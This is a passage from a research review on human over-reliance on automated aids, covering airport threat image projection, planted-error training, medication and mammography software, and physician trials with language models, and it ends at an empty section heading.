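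None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary work, which is when Manzey and colleagues expect over-reliance to develop. So although a single course may have a lasting benefit, there is little direct evidence that it does.

### Planting threats at airport checkpoints

An employer who doubts that the effect will last can keep planting errors during live work. This would also make checking more rewarding. If an aid makes one error in every 100 outputs and the employer plants two more, a person who checks everything finds an error about every 33 checks instead of every 100.

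Airports already do something similar. Security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for bombs, guns and knives, but real ones rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds prerecorded X-ray images of such objects to the images of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that these fictional threats typically appear in 1 to 4 percent of bags.

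A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the image again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it was not, staff examine the bag further, for example by hand. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a message that also appears when a screener does not spot a fictional threat in time, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Screeners therefore learn about their misses, whereas users of an automated aid often do not.

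The screening system at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied tested people far more often than any of the training experiments did. It added fictional threats to 2.9 percent of images. Over four years, 728 screeners responded to 1,199,838 fictional threats, an average of about 1,650 each, while trainees in the missed-fault experiment met two planted errors. The screeners also knew that the system was monitoring them, so the scheme did not depend on secrecy.

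### What happens when targets are rare

The case for planting threats rests largely on laboratory research into how people search for rare things. In one simulation of baggage screening, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A likely reason is that people who keep finding nothing start ending each search sooner.

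*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews evidence for this explanation. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide more quickly that no target is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some of the improvement in detection from planting targets may therefore come from people reporting targets more readily rather than seeing better.

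Over-reliance resembles this problem because a screener who has searched hundreds of harmless bags and an operator who has checked hundreds of correct diagnoses have both learned that checking rarely finds anything. A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says the rarity of targets affects people regardless of experience and training. It recommends making targets more common. It says threat image projection does this and so keeps officers searching persistently. If over-reliance works in the same way, planting errors in live work should help more than planting them in a course.

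Buser and colleagues compared how well screeners at real checkpoints detected fictional threats with how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Success with fictional threats predicted success in the covert tests. This shows that the fictional threats measure a screener's skill, but not that they improve it. To show an improvement, researchers would need to also run covert tests on comparable screeners who worked without fictional threats.

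Planting threats does not keep attention steady either. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport checkpoints in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high, even with one fictional threat in every few dozen bags. Performance might have fallen further without the planted threats.

Planting errors in live work may also not help staff catch types of error that nobody planted. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very bad at detecting items that almost never appeared. *Relative Prevalence* describes older experiments in which people searched for several letters and found the common ones more often and faster than the rare ones. Staff who regularly encountered planted wrong doses might therefore stay alert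 to wrong doses but still miss a rarer kind of error.

### Why screening is only an analogue

Airports plant fictional threats for screeners to find, not mistakes by an automated aid. The X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic detection of explosives, so screeners had no advice to over-rely on. A screener who missed a fictional gun learned that he had searched badly, but he could not learn from it that a machine's advice was wrong. The experiments on missed faults and wrong diagnoses give little reason to assume that people who learn one of these lessons will also learn the other.

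Some newer machines draw a red frame around suspicious objects. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested a simulated version of such an aid on 30 certified screeners and 31 students, half of whom worked without it. The aid was right 75 percent of the time. Its errors were false alarms and "miscues", in which it framed a harmless object although a gun or knife was elsewhere in the image. Miscues can be dangerous; in another test, screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector marked the wrong part of the image.

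The screeners followed the simulated aid more than the students did, both when it reported a target and when it reported none, although the two groups rated their trust in it about equally. If the screeners were used to fictional threats, as many are, this had apparently not made them warier of an aid than people who had never screened a bag. But following an aid is not always over-reliance. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners may have used it to confirm decisions they had made using their own expertise. Accepting its reports of "no target" was also safe, because it never missed a target.

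An airport with such an aid could plant a miss by adding a fictional gun to an image and leaving it unframed, a false alarm by drawing a frame around a harmless hairdryer, or a miscue by doing both in the same image. Covert tests could then show whether screeners who regularly met these planted errors caught more of the aid's real ones.

The planted errors would have to look like real ones, which airports find difficult even with simple threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing fictional threats. The screeners judged 34 percent of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed the threat in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65 percent of the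 images unrealistic when the system placed threats among loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when it placed them in a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for these flaws instead of for weapons. The same could happen with an automated aid. If its real errors are plausible and the planted ones are crude, people can become very good at catching the planted errors while still accepting the real ones.

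## What planted errors cost

Practice with planted errors takes training time, and afterwards people may check an aid more than its accuracy justifies. The practice may also make their work more complicated and lead them to reject correct advice. The experiments on planted errors measured the training time and some of the extra checking. Most of the evidence for the other two effects comes from studies of other questions, so they are still largely inferred.

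### When a check pays

A check is worth making when:

error rate × chance that the check catches an error × loss from an accepted error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80 percent of errors, and an accepted error wastes 100 minutes. If the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If the aid is wrong 1 percent of the time, each check saves only 0.8 minutes, so the user would save time by accepting the advice unchecked. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.25 percent.

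Trainees in the missed-fault experiment saw the aid fail on two practice faults out of ten. Someone who took that 20 percent as the aid's normal error rate would expect each check to save 16 minutes, so he would check everything. What this costs him depends on how often the aid really fails:

| True error rate | Minutes saved per one-minute check | Result of checking 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
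| 0.1% | 0.08 | 920 minutes lost |
| 1% | 0.8 | 200 minutes lost |
| 2% | 1.6 | 600 minutes gained |

At a true error rate of 1 percent, he loses only 12 seconds per output, which most employers could accept. But a person who expects to save 16 minutes has no reason to stop checking after one minute. If he spent five minutes checking each output and caught every error, he would save an average of one minute per output, for a net loss of four minutes.

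The exaggerated rate does no harm if an accepted error does either very little or very great damage. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80 percent of errors. A trainee who believes the error rate is 20 percent will skip the check if an accepted error would lose him less than about 6 minutes. If the true rate is 1 percent, he should check everything once an error would lose him more than 125 minutes. He therefore wastes time only when the loss is between those figures. Overestimating how often the software fails is less of a problem for a hospital worried about fatal doses, as long as its staff still use the software, than for an office that uses an aid to sort invoices.

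If an employer plants two errors in live work for every real one, checking feels three times as rewarding, but catching a planted error saves nobody any work. If the real errors are too rare or too minor to justify checking, planting more will only persuade people to make checks that aren't worth the effort.

Trainers could try to correct the exaggeration by telling trainees the aid's true error rate at the end of the course. This would take almost no effort, but it might not change what people do, since a stated percentage did not improve decisions in the phishing experiments.

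### Training time

In the missed-fault experiment, both groups practised for an hour, whether or not their aid failed. If staff need an hour to learn the aid anyway, planting errors in that hour adds little except feedback and the trainers' preparation.

If the practice takes an extra hour and each accepted error wastes 100 minutes, the practice has to prevent 0.6 accepted errors per person to save as much time as it takes. Among the 88 Berlin students, an early failure reduced commission errors at the next failure by 16 percentage points, which would save 16 minutes per person. In the missed-fault experiment, omission errors fell by 62 points, which would save 62 minutes. On the smaller estimate, preventing errors at the next failure would save more than the extra hour only if each accepted error wasted more than about six hours. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the benefit would be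 larger if the practice also prevented errors at later failures.

The effect of the practice may also wear off before the aid next fails. If an aid is wrong about 1 percent of faults and a plant has one fault a week, the operator will wait about two years on average for an error.

### Checking on the job

The Berlin experiments measured some of the extra checking people do after seeing an aid fail. Whether this checking is wasteful depends on how often the aid fails in ordinary use, which a simulation with scripted failures cannot show.

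A study of medical students using simulated prescribing software gives a better idea of what checking takes and what it yields. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed how 120 students used a drug reference built into the software. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one, and in the rest it gave no warnings. The researchers had told the students that the warnings could be wrong and that they should double-check them.

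When students opened the reference, they spent about 34 percent of their time reading it if they had no warnings, and about 18 percent if they had correct ones. Part of the benefit of a good aid is therefore that people check less. If planted errors made prescribers check as much as they would without the software, the extra reading would take up roughly a sixth of their time. The software would still catch mistakes, but it would save them less work.

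Many of the checks also failed. Of the students who looked up a safe medicine after a false warning, 45.9 percent still left it out, although the reference contradicted the warning. When the software gave no warning about a dangerous medicine, about the same share of students who opened the right page still missed it. So a check caught roughly 54 percent of the software's errors, well below the 80 percent assumed in the example above. If 2 percent of the software's answers are wrong and each error loses 100 minutes, a one-minute check that catches 54 percent of errors saves an average of 1.08 minutes, barely more than it takes.

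Longer checks seemed to work better. Students who resisted a false warning spent 29.7 percent of their time on the references, compared with 23.6 percent for those who followed it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think the lack of checking very probably caused the errors, but a student who notices a contradiction may also keep reading because of it. If planted errors teach people to read more carefully, people could check more effectively as well as more often, and the added benefit would make up for some of the extra work. None of the planted-error experiments measured this trade-off.

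### A more complex task

Planted errors can also complicate a job. Since people seem to learn to guard against each kind of failure separately, a thorough course would teach several checks, and people would have to remember which one to use on each output. When errors are planted during live work, people also have to tell drills from real problems.

Practice with planted errors could lose some of its benefit if it adds to people's mental load by teaching them to make more checks without making any of those checks easier. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. Human factors researchers had mostly held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. The review found it in single tasks too, typically when people were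 diagnosing something rather than monitoring it, and when verification was complex. Lyell and Coiera suggest that remedies might focus on reducing mental load.

The evidence for this suggestion is patchy. Lyell and Coiera call the literature fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether people with an aid did significantly worse than people without one. Complex tasks may also differ from simple ones in other ways, so comparing studies cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

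The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly. Simple scenarios listed three medicines, and complex ones listed eight, with more symptoms, allergies and test results to compare them against. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that complexity had no detectable effect on how often students made errors because of the software. When the software failed to warn them, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2 percent of simple scenarios and 75.0 percent of complex ones. Interrupting students with a dose calculation made no reliable difference either.

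The difference in complexity may have been too small to have an effect. Without warnings, students missed the dangerous medicine in 45.8 percent of simple scenarios and 48.3 percent of complex ones, so the longer lists barely made the task harder even for people working alone. The students also had no time limit. Complexity might still have an effect on a hospital ward.

Complexity did change how students checked. They spent 33.6 percent of their time on the references in simple scenarios and 19.5 percent in complex ones. Given the median times of 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, that is roughly 55 seconds of reading in a simple scenario and 63 in a complex one. These estimates are imprecise because the percentages cover only scenarios in which students opened a reference, while the median times cover all scenarios. Complex scenarios had five more medicines to check, so the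 reading time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8.

A course that teaches more checks could have a similar result if people make each check more hastily, so that the total stays about the same. This is only an inference, because no planted-error experiment varied the number of checks people had to make.

Reducing mental load may not be the right aim. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera report that a separate analysis of the same experiment found a lower mental load among students who missed a dangerous medicine than among those who caught it. The students who missed it were apparently putting in less effort, so it seems unlikely that the work overwhelmed them. The finding also suggests that vigilance is tiring, and an employer who wants people to stay vigilant for a whole shift has to take that into account.

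### Correct advice that users reject

Rejecting correct advice can do more harm than the extra checking. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1 percent of scenarios without warnings, in 8.3 percent when the software warned them correctly, and in 77.8 percent when it failed to warn them. If those rates held however often the software failed, it would have to miss about 59 percent of dangerous medicines before students would miss fewer without it.

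If the software misses 1 percent of dangerous medicines, and a course with planted errors makes prescribers as careful in those cases as they would be without the software, prescribers would miss 49.1 percent of those medicines instead of 77.8 percent. This would prevent about 0.3 mistakes for every 100 dangerous medicines. But the course might also lead prescribers to override more correct warnings, and each such override lets a dangerous medicine through. The benefit would disappear if the rate of these overrides rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 8.3 to 8.6 percent. If the software missed 10 percent of dangerous medicines, the course would still prevent more mistakes than it caused as long as the override rate rose by less than about 3 percentage points.

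The calculation leaves out false warnings. Prescribers who resisted more of them would give patients more of the safe medicines they need, which would offset a somewhat larger rise in overrides. Even so, when an aid is usually right, a small loss of confidence in its correct advice can outweigh a large improvement in catching its errors.

Students overrode some correct warnings even without planted errors. They often gave the reason for the treatment, or noted that the patient regularly took the medicine, but neither made the medicine safe. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a general tendency toward disuse, in which people with diagnostic aids perform below the best level they could reach. In that study, 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. According to its subtitle, operators use such aids "less efficiently" as the aids become more useful. Training that makes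 people more suspicious could worsen this disuse.

There is some direct evidence that seeing errors makes people distrust a good aid. In three studies by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003), students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. If planted errors have the same effect, trainees may finish the course underestimating the aid.

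*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing planted errors. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, and arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail. Participants predicted each result, earning 10 cents for a correct guess, and then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

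Next they bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The computer drew a random price for each task, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is really worth. For someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to go on failing at the same rate, that value is 50 cents multiplied by the success rate:

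| Failures in ten attempts | Value of using the tool | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

As Anthis and colleagues expected, people who had seen more errors bid less. But their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. A trainee who takes a 20 percent failure rate in practice at face value therefore looks like a worst case, since real people may respond much less to the rate they see. If so, planting a second or third error might add little under-reliance beyond what the first one causes.

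The low bids are more worrying. Even people who had seen nine successes out of ten bid 18 cents less than the chance was worth on this calculation. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because many people dislike gambling, and participants had to write the description themselves and may have doubted they could do it well. The experiment also had no group that saw ten successes, so it cannot show whether the single error lowered the bids or people would have bid 27 cents anyway, which is what a trainer planning to plant one error would most like to know.

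Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones, but the average bids of 23 and 25 cents did not differ reliably. This is mildly good news for trainers, because a planted error has to be obvious enough for trainees to discover, and an obvious error may not reduce later use much more than a subtle one would. However, failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, and the experiment measured willingness to use a tool rather than to accept its answers.

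There is little direct evidence from failure training, since Bahner and colleagues did not report how often their trainees rejected correct diagnoses. In the process-control experiment with 40 people, the type of training had no strong effect on performance. If training on a system that fails half the time had made people reject a lot of good help, their performance should have suffered, so the loss may be modest. But a moderate loss could go undetected in a group that small, and even a small one would matter for an aid as valuable as the prescribing software.

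### Explaining the errors

Trainers could explain each planted error after the trainee has met it. In the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. This offered some protection against under-reliance, but an explanation can apparently also make an unreliable aid seem acceptable, perhaps because people who understand an error feel they could spot the next one. A course that explained its planted errors might therefore leave trainees as over-reliant as before.

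Two driving-simulator experiments tested how people respond to a failure they have already experienced or heard about. In one, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove them along a motorway. During a practice drive, everyone had experienced a malfunction in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside, but nobody had explained what might cause it. When the same malfunction happened to 16 of them in the main drive, their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.74 by the next measurement.

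In the other experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told about half of them beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. This group also experienced a malfunction during practice. The second group learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. When a malfunction occurred in the main drive, trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 in the first group and from 5.60 to 5.13 in the second.

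The advance information seems to have softened the loss of trust, but the two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers found a reliable dip and recovery in trust in one group but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice malfunction, because the same people received both.

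In one experiment, people who had met a malfunction in practice without an explanation still lost 0.63 points of trust when it happened again. In the other, people who had both the practice and an explanation lost 0.08. This suggests that the explanation did more than the practice to prevent the loss of trust, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including the game people played and whether the car sometimes handed back control. The explanation did not reliably lower trust before the drive, so a specific warning about a car's weaknesses need not put people off using it.

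The dips in trust were also brief, even without an explanation. If trust in a workplace aid recovers as quickly, a planted error may make people under-rely on it only briefly. However, the researchers measured trust with questionnaires and did not record whether people used the automation less. The car also alerted people to its malfunctions, so unlike users of a prescribing aid, they did not have to notice errors themselves.

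Trainers could check whether an explanation restores too much trust by following it with a short test that mixes correct outputs with a new error of the same kind. If trainees accept the correct outputs but miss the error, the explanation has reassured them too much. If they catch the error but also reject several correct outputs, they need more practice using the aid when it works properly.

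## Evidence from present-day AI assistants

On the Berlin laboratory's simulated spacecraft, the aid named a single fault, and a few gauges showed whether it was right. A language model can answer almost any question, and its answer may be partly right and partly wrong. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out, these models state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so readers can't tell the two apart by the wording. In one court brief, lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up.

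Those errors were easy to check because anyone can look up a case, but a diagnosis is harder to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that when software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can easily check it by looking there, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If he is right, a planted error might make doctors suspicious of a language model without giving them a practical way to act on the suspicion.

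The variety of errors that language models make is also a problem for practice with planted errors. A model can invent a source, get a dose wrong or leave out the most likely diagnosis, but the Berlin trainees learned to guard only against the kind of failure they had experienced.

These are reasons for doubt rather than findings. Most research on current AI uses planted errors to measure over-reliance, and much less of it tests ways to reduce over-reliance.

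### Image-reading systems

An early and much-cited example is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

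| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, so part of each gap may be due to help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. Sánchez also notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that nothing depended on the readings. The study is good evidence that radiologists can follow bad advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

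The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in one session, many more errors than the Berlin trainees saw during practice. Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of those 12 cases wrong. The averages could hide some improvement towards the end. But if nobody told the radiologists which suggestions had been wrong, many of them probably thought the system was still doing well.

In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several remedies, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these remedies. In the personnel-selection study, reminding participants of their responsibility did not reliably change their checking.

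Image-reading software can also mislead readers by failing to mark an abnormality. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, readers looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI.

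This is an omission error, and it looks much like what happened in Berlin when the aid failed to raise an alarm. The similarity gives some reason to think practice with missed faults could help here too. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

In live screening, the benefits of AI seem to outweigh this harm. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Training that made radiologists discount the AI's prompts could reduce the gain in detection.

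### Physicians with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial of a language model, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

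Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, sets out the scoring. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part. Scoring each part suits studies of language models better than just counting commission errors, because a physician may reject the wrong diagnosis in a recommendation but still accept a bad argument from it. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing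 which group each participant was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If those physicians did as well on the unaltered cases as the first group did overall, they scored about 62 percent on the altered ones on both measures. Only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the drop among those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

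The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but some of it may have come from physicians who recognized that a recommendation was wrong and rejected it. They could have scored lower without being misled, because they would have had to work out the case alone while physicians in the other group had a good answer in front of them.

Physicians seem to do much worse without a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians with training in AI completed up to six cases each. Those with a language model scored 71.4 percent on average, and those without one scored 42.6 percent. The cases may have been harder than in the later trial, so the 62 percent scored with bad advice there doesn't show that bad advice is better than none. A third group without ChatGPT in the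 later trial would have shown how much of the drop came from losing good advice and how much came from over-reliance.

### What the physician trial leaves untested

The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how an untrained group would have done. The course might have halved the effect of the wrong advice or made no difference.

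The trial provides even less evidence on whether planted errors reduce over-reliance. The errors served to test the physicians, and the trial ended once they had finished the six cases. One more session would have made it almost exactly the experiment that is missing. The researchers could have told the second group which recommendations were wrong and why, then given both groups new cases with new errors. That would have shown what encountering errors adds to a long and fairly thorough warning.

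It is also unclear whether the remedy should aim to make people distrust AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Physicians may find it hard to reject a definite answer when they are unsure of their own. If so, planted errors might help by giving them practice at disagreeing, but lowering their opinion of the software would help less.

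More distrust could also do harm, because physicians already fail to use good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. In an American trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Goh and colleagues did not measure why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone, but one explanation they propose is that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

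### A warning about each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a specific warning as a remedy for over-reliance, but did not test practice with errors. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

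Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three altered cases, it would be about 15 points on each. This is the best result so far for a warning about a language model, and it fits the argument that a warning should identify which outputs to doubt. A traffic light does this because it changes from case to case, unlike an accuracy figure alone. The same group received both, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The overall score also doesn't show whether the ratings helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept right advice, or both.

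Planted errors may have made this remedy look better than it is. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models had no reason to make the same mistakes and could well have detected them. When a language model errs on its own, perhaps because a case is unusual or misleading, other models may make the same error and give the recommendation a green light. A physician who had learned to rely on the light would then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

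Trainers who write planted errors by hand face a similar problem, which they could avoid by collecting mistakes that the model has really made.

### Disclaimers on language-model output

Most people who use a language model get, at most, a line of text saying that the model can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a disclaimer with two other interventions and with advice given without any intervention. They recruited 400 people online and analysed the answers of 397, about 100 in each group.

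Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice for each logic question and showed each about equally often.

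The disclaimer combined a generic warning with an instruction to verify. It appeared below every piece of advice and began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. A third group received advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer the reasons supported.

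On the logic questions, when a person's first answer differed from the advice, the results were:

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers both reliably helped people resist wrong advice, but people also followed less of the right advice. Those drops were not statistically reliable, though a 14-point drop would matter a lot if it were real.

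The disclaimer appeared to do better, as it was the only intervention after which people followed more right advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. The ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, and chance alone would produce such a difference about 4 percent of the time.

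That is weak evidence for a surprising result. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times: for each of three interventions, once on the logic questions and three times on the estimates, using a different analysis each time. Only this one comparison passed the 5 percent threshold. If no intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass 46 percent of the time. The real figure is lower because the three analyses of the estimates overlap.

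The disclaimer did not reliably improve people's final answers either. Across all groups, 36.0 percent of answers to the logic questions were right before the advice and 46.1 percent were right after it. If people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it, 62.1 percent would have been right. Resisting wrong advice often made no difference because people's own answers were often wrong too.

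In the jar task, advice counted as bad if following it would not have improved a person's first estimate. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people who saw the disclaimer followed 74 percent of the good advice, compared with 80 percent without it, and resisted 47 percent of the bad advice, compared with 39 percent. Neither difference was reliable by itself, but a separate measure of how far people moved towards the advice was reliably lower with the disclaimer. The disclaimer seems to have made people rely less on the advice in general, without helping them see which advice was bad.

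Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is bad. Taking the figures for the jars at face value, the disclaimer blocks 8 more pieces of bad advice out of every 100 and loses 6 pieces of good advice out of every 100. If p is the share of disagreements in which the advice is bad, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the disclaimer breaks even when:

8 × p = 6 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 43%

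With a better model than that, the disclaimer would do more harm than good. The same calculation gives about 44 percent for highlighting on the logic questions and about 30 percent for implied answers. These estimates are very rough, since most of the underlying changes could be chance. But they show why a remedy that only makes people more doubtful can look better than it is in an experiment where the advice is wrong half the time.

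People's confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because their confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following correct advice.

The median participant finished in under ten minutes and saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it over time, as they ignore alarms that usually turn out to be false. Skitka's finding that a constant on-screen reminder had no effect gives this some support. Answering first may also have made participants more careful than they would be with a chatbot at work.

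### General and targeted warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI. A hallucination is a plausible answer that does not match the facts or the source it should be based on. An organisation-backed advisor is a system that people reasonably take to speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot. Few of the studies used such an advisor, and most tested search tools, quizzes or simulated advice.

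Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Those who saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes took its advice about as often as those who saw no notice. Spearing and colleagues found that source-focused interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular AI-generated false statements.

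More specific warnings seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Such warnings are hard to write for a model that answers questions on any subject.

Making answers easier to check also seems to help. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. An explanation without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because it made an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

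Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but few measured whether people doubted an answer or checked it. So when a disclaimer fails, we usually cannot tell whether people ignored it, believed it but did not check, or checked and missed the error. A record of which sources people opened would help, as the record of opened gauges did in Berlin.

Organisations have a legal reason to care whether practice reduces over-reliance more than warnings do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues think that warning users that a system may make errors gives an organisation only limited legal protection.

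### Training people on planted AI errors

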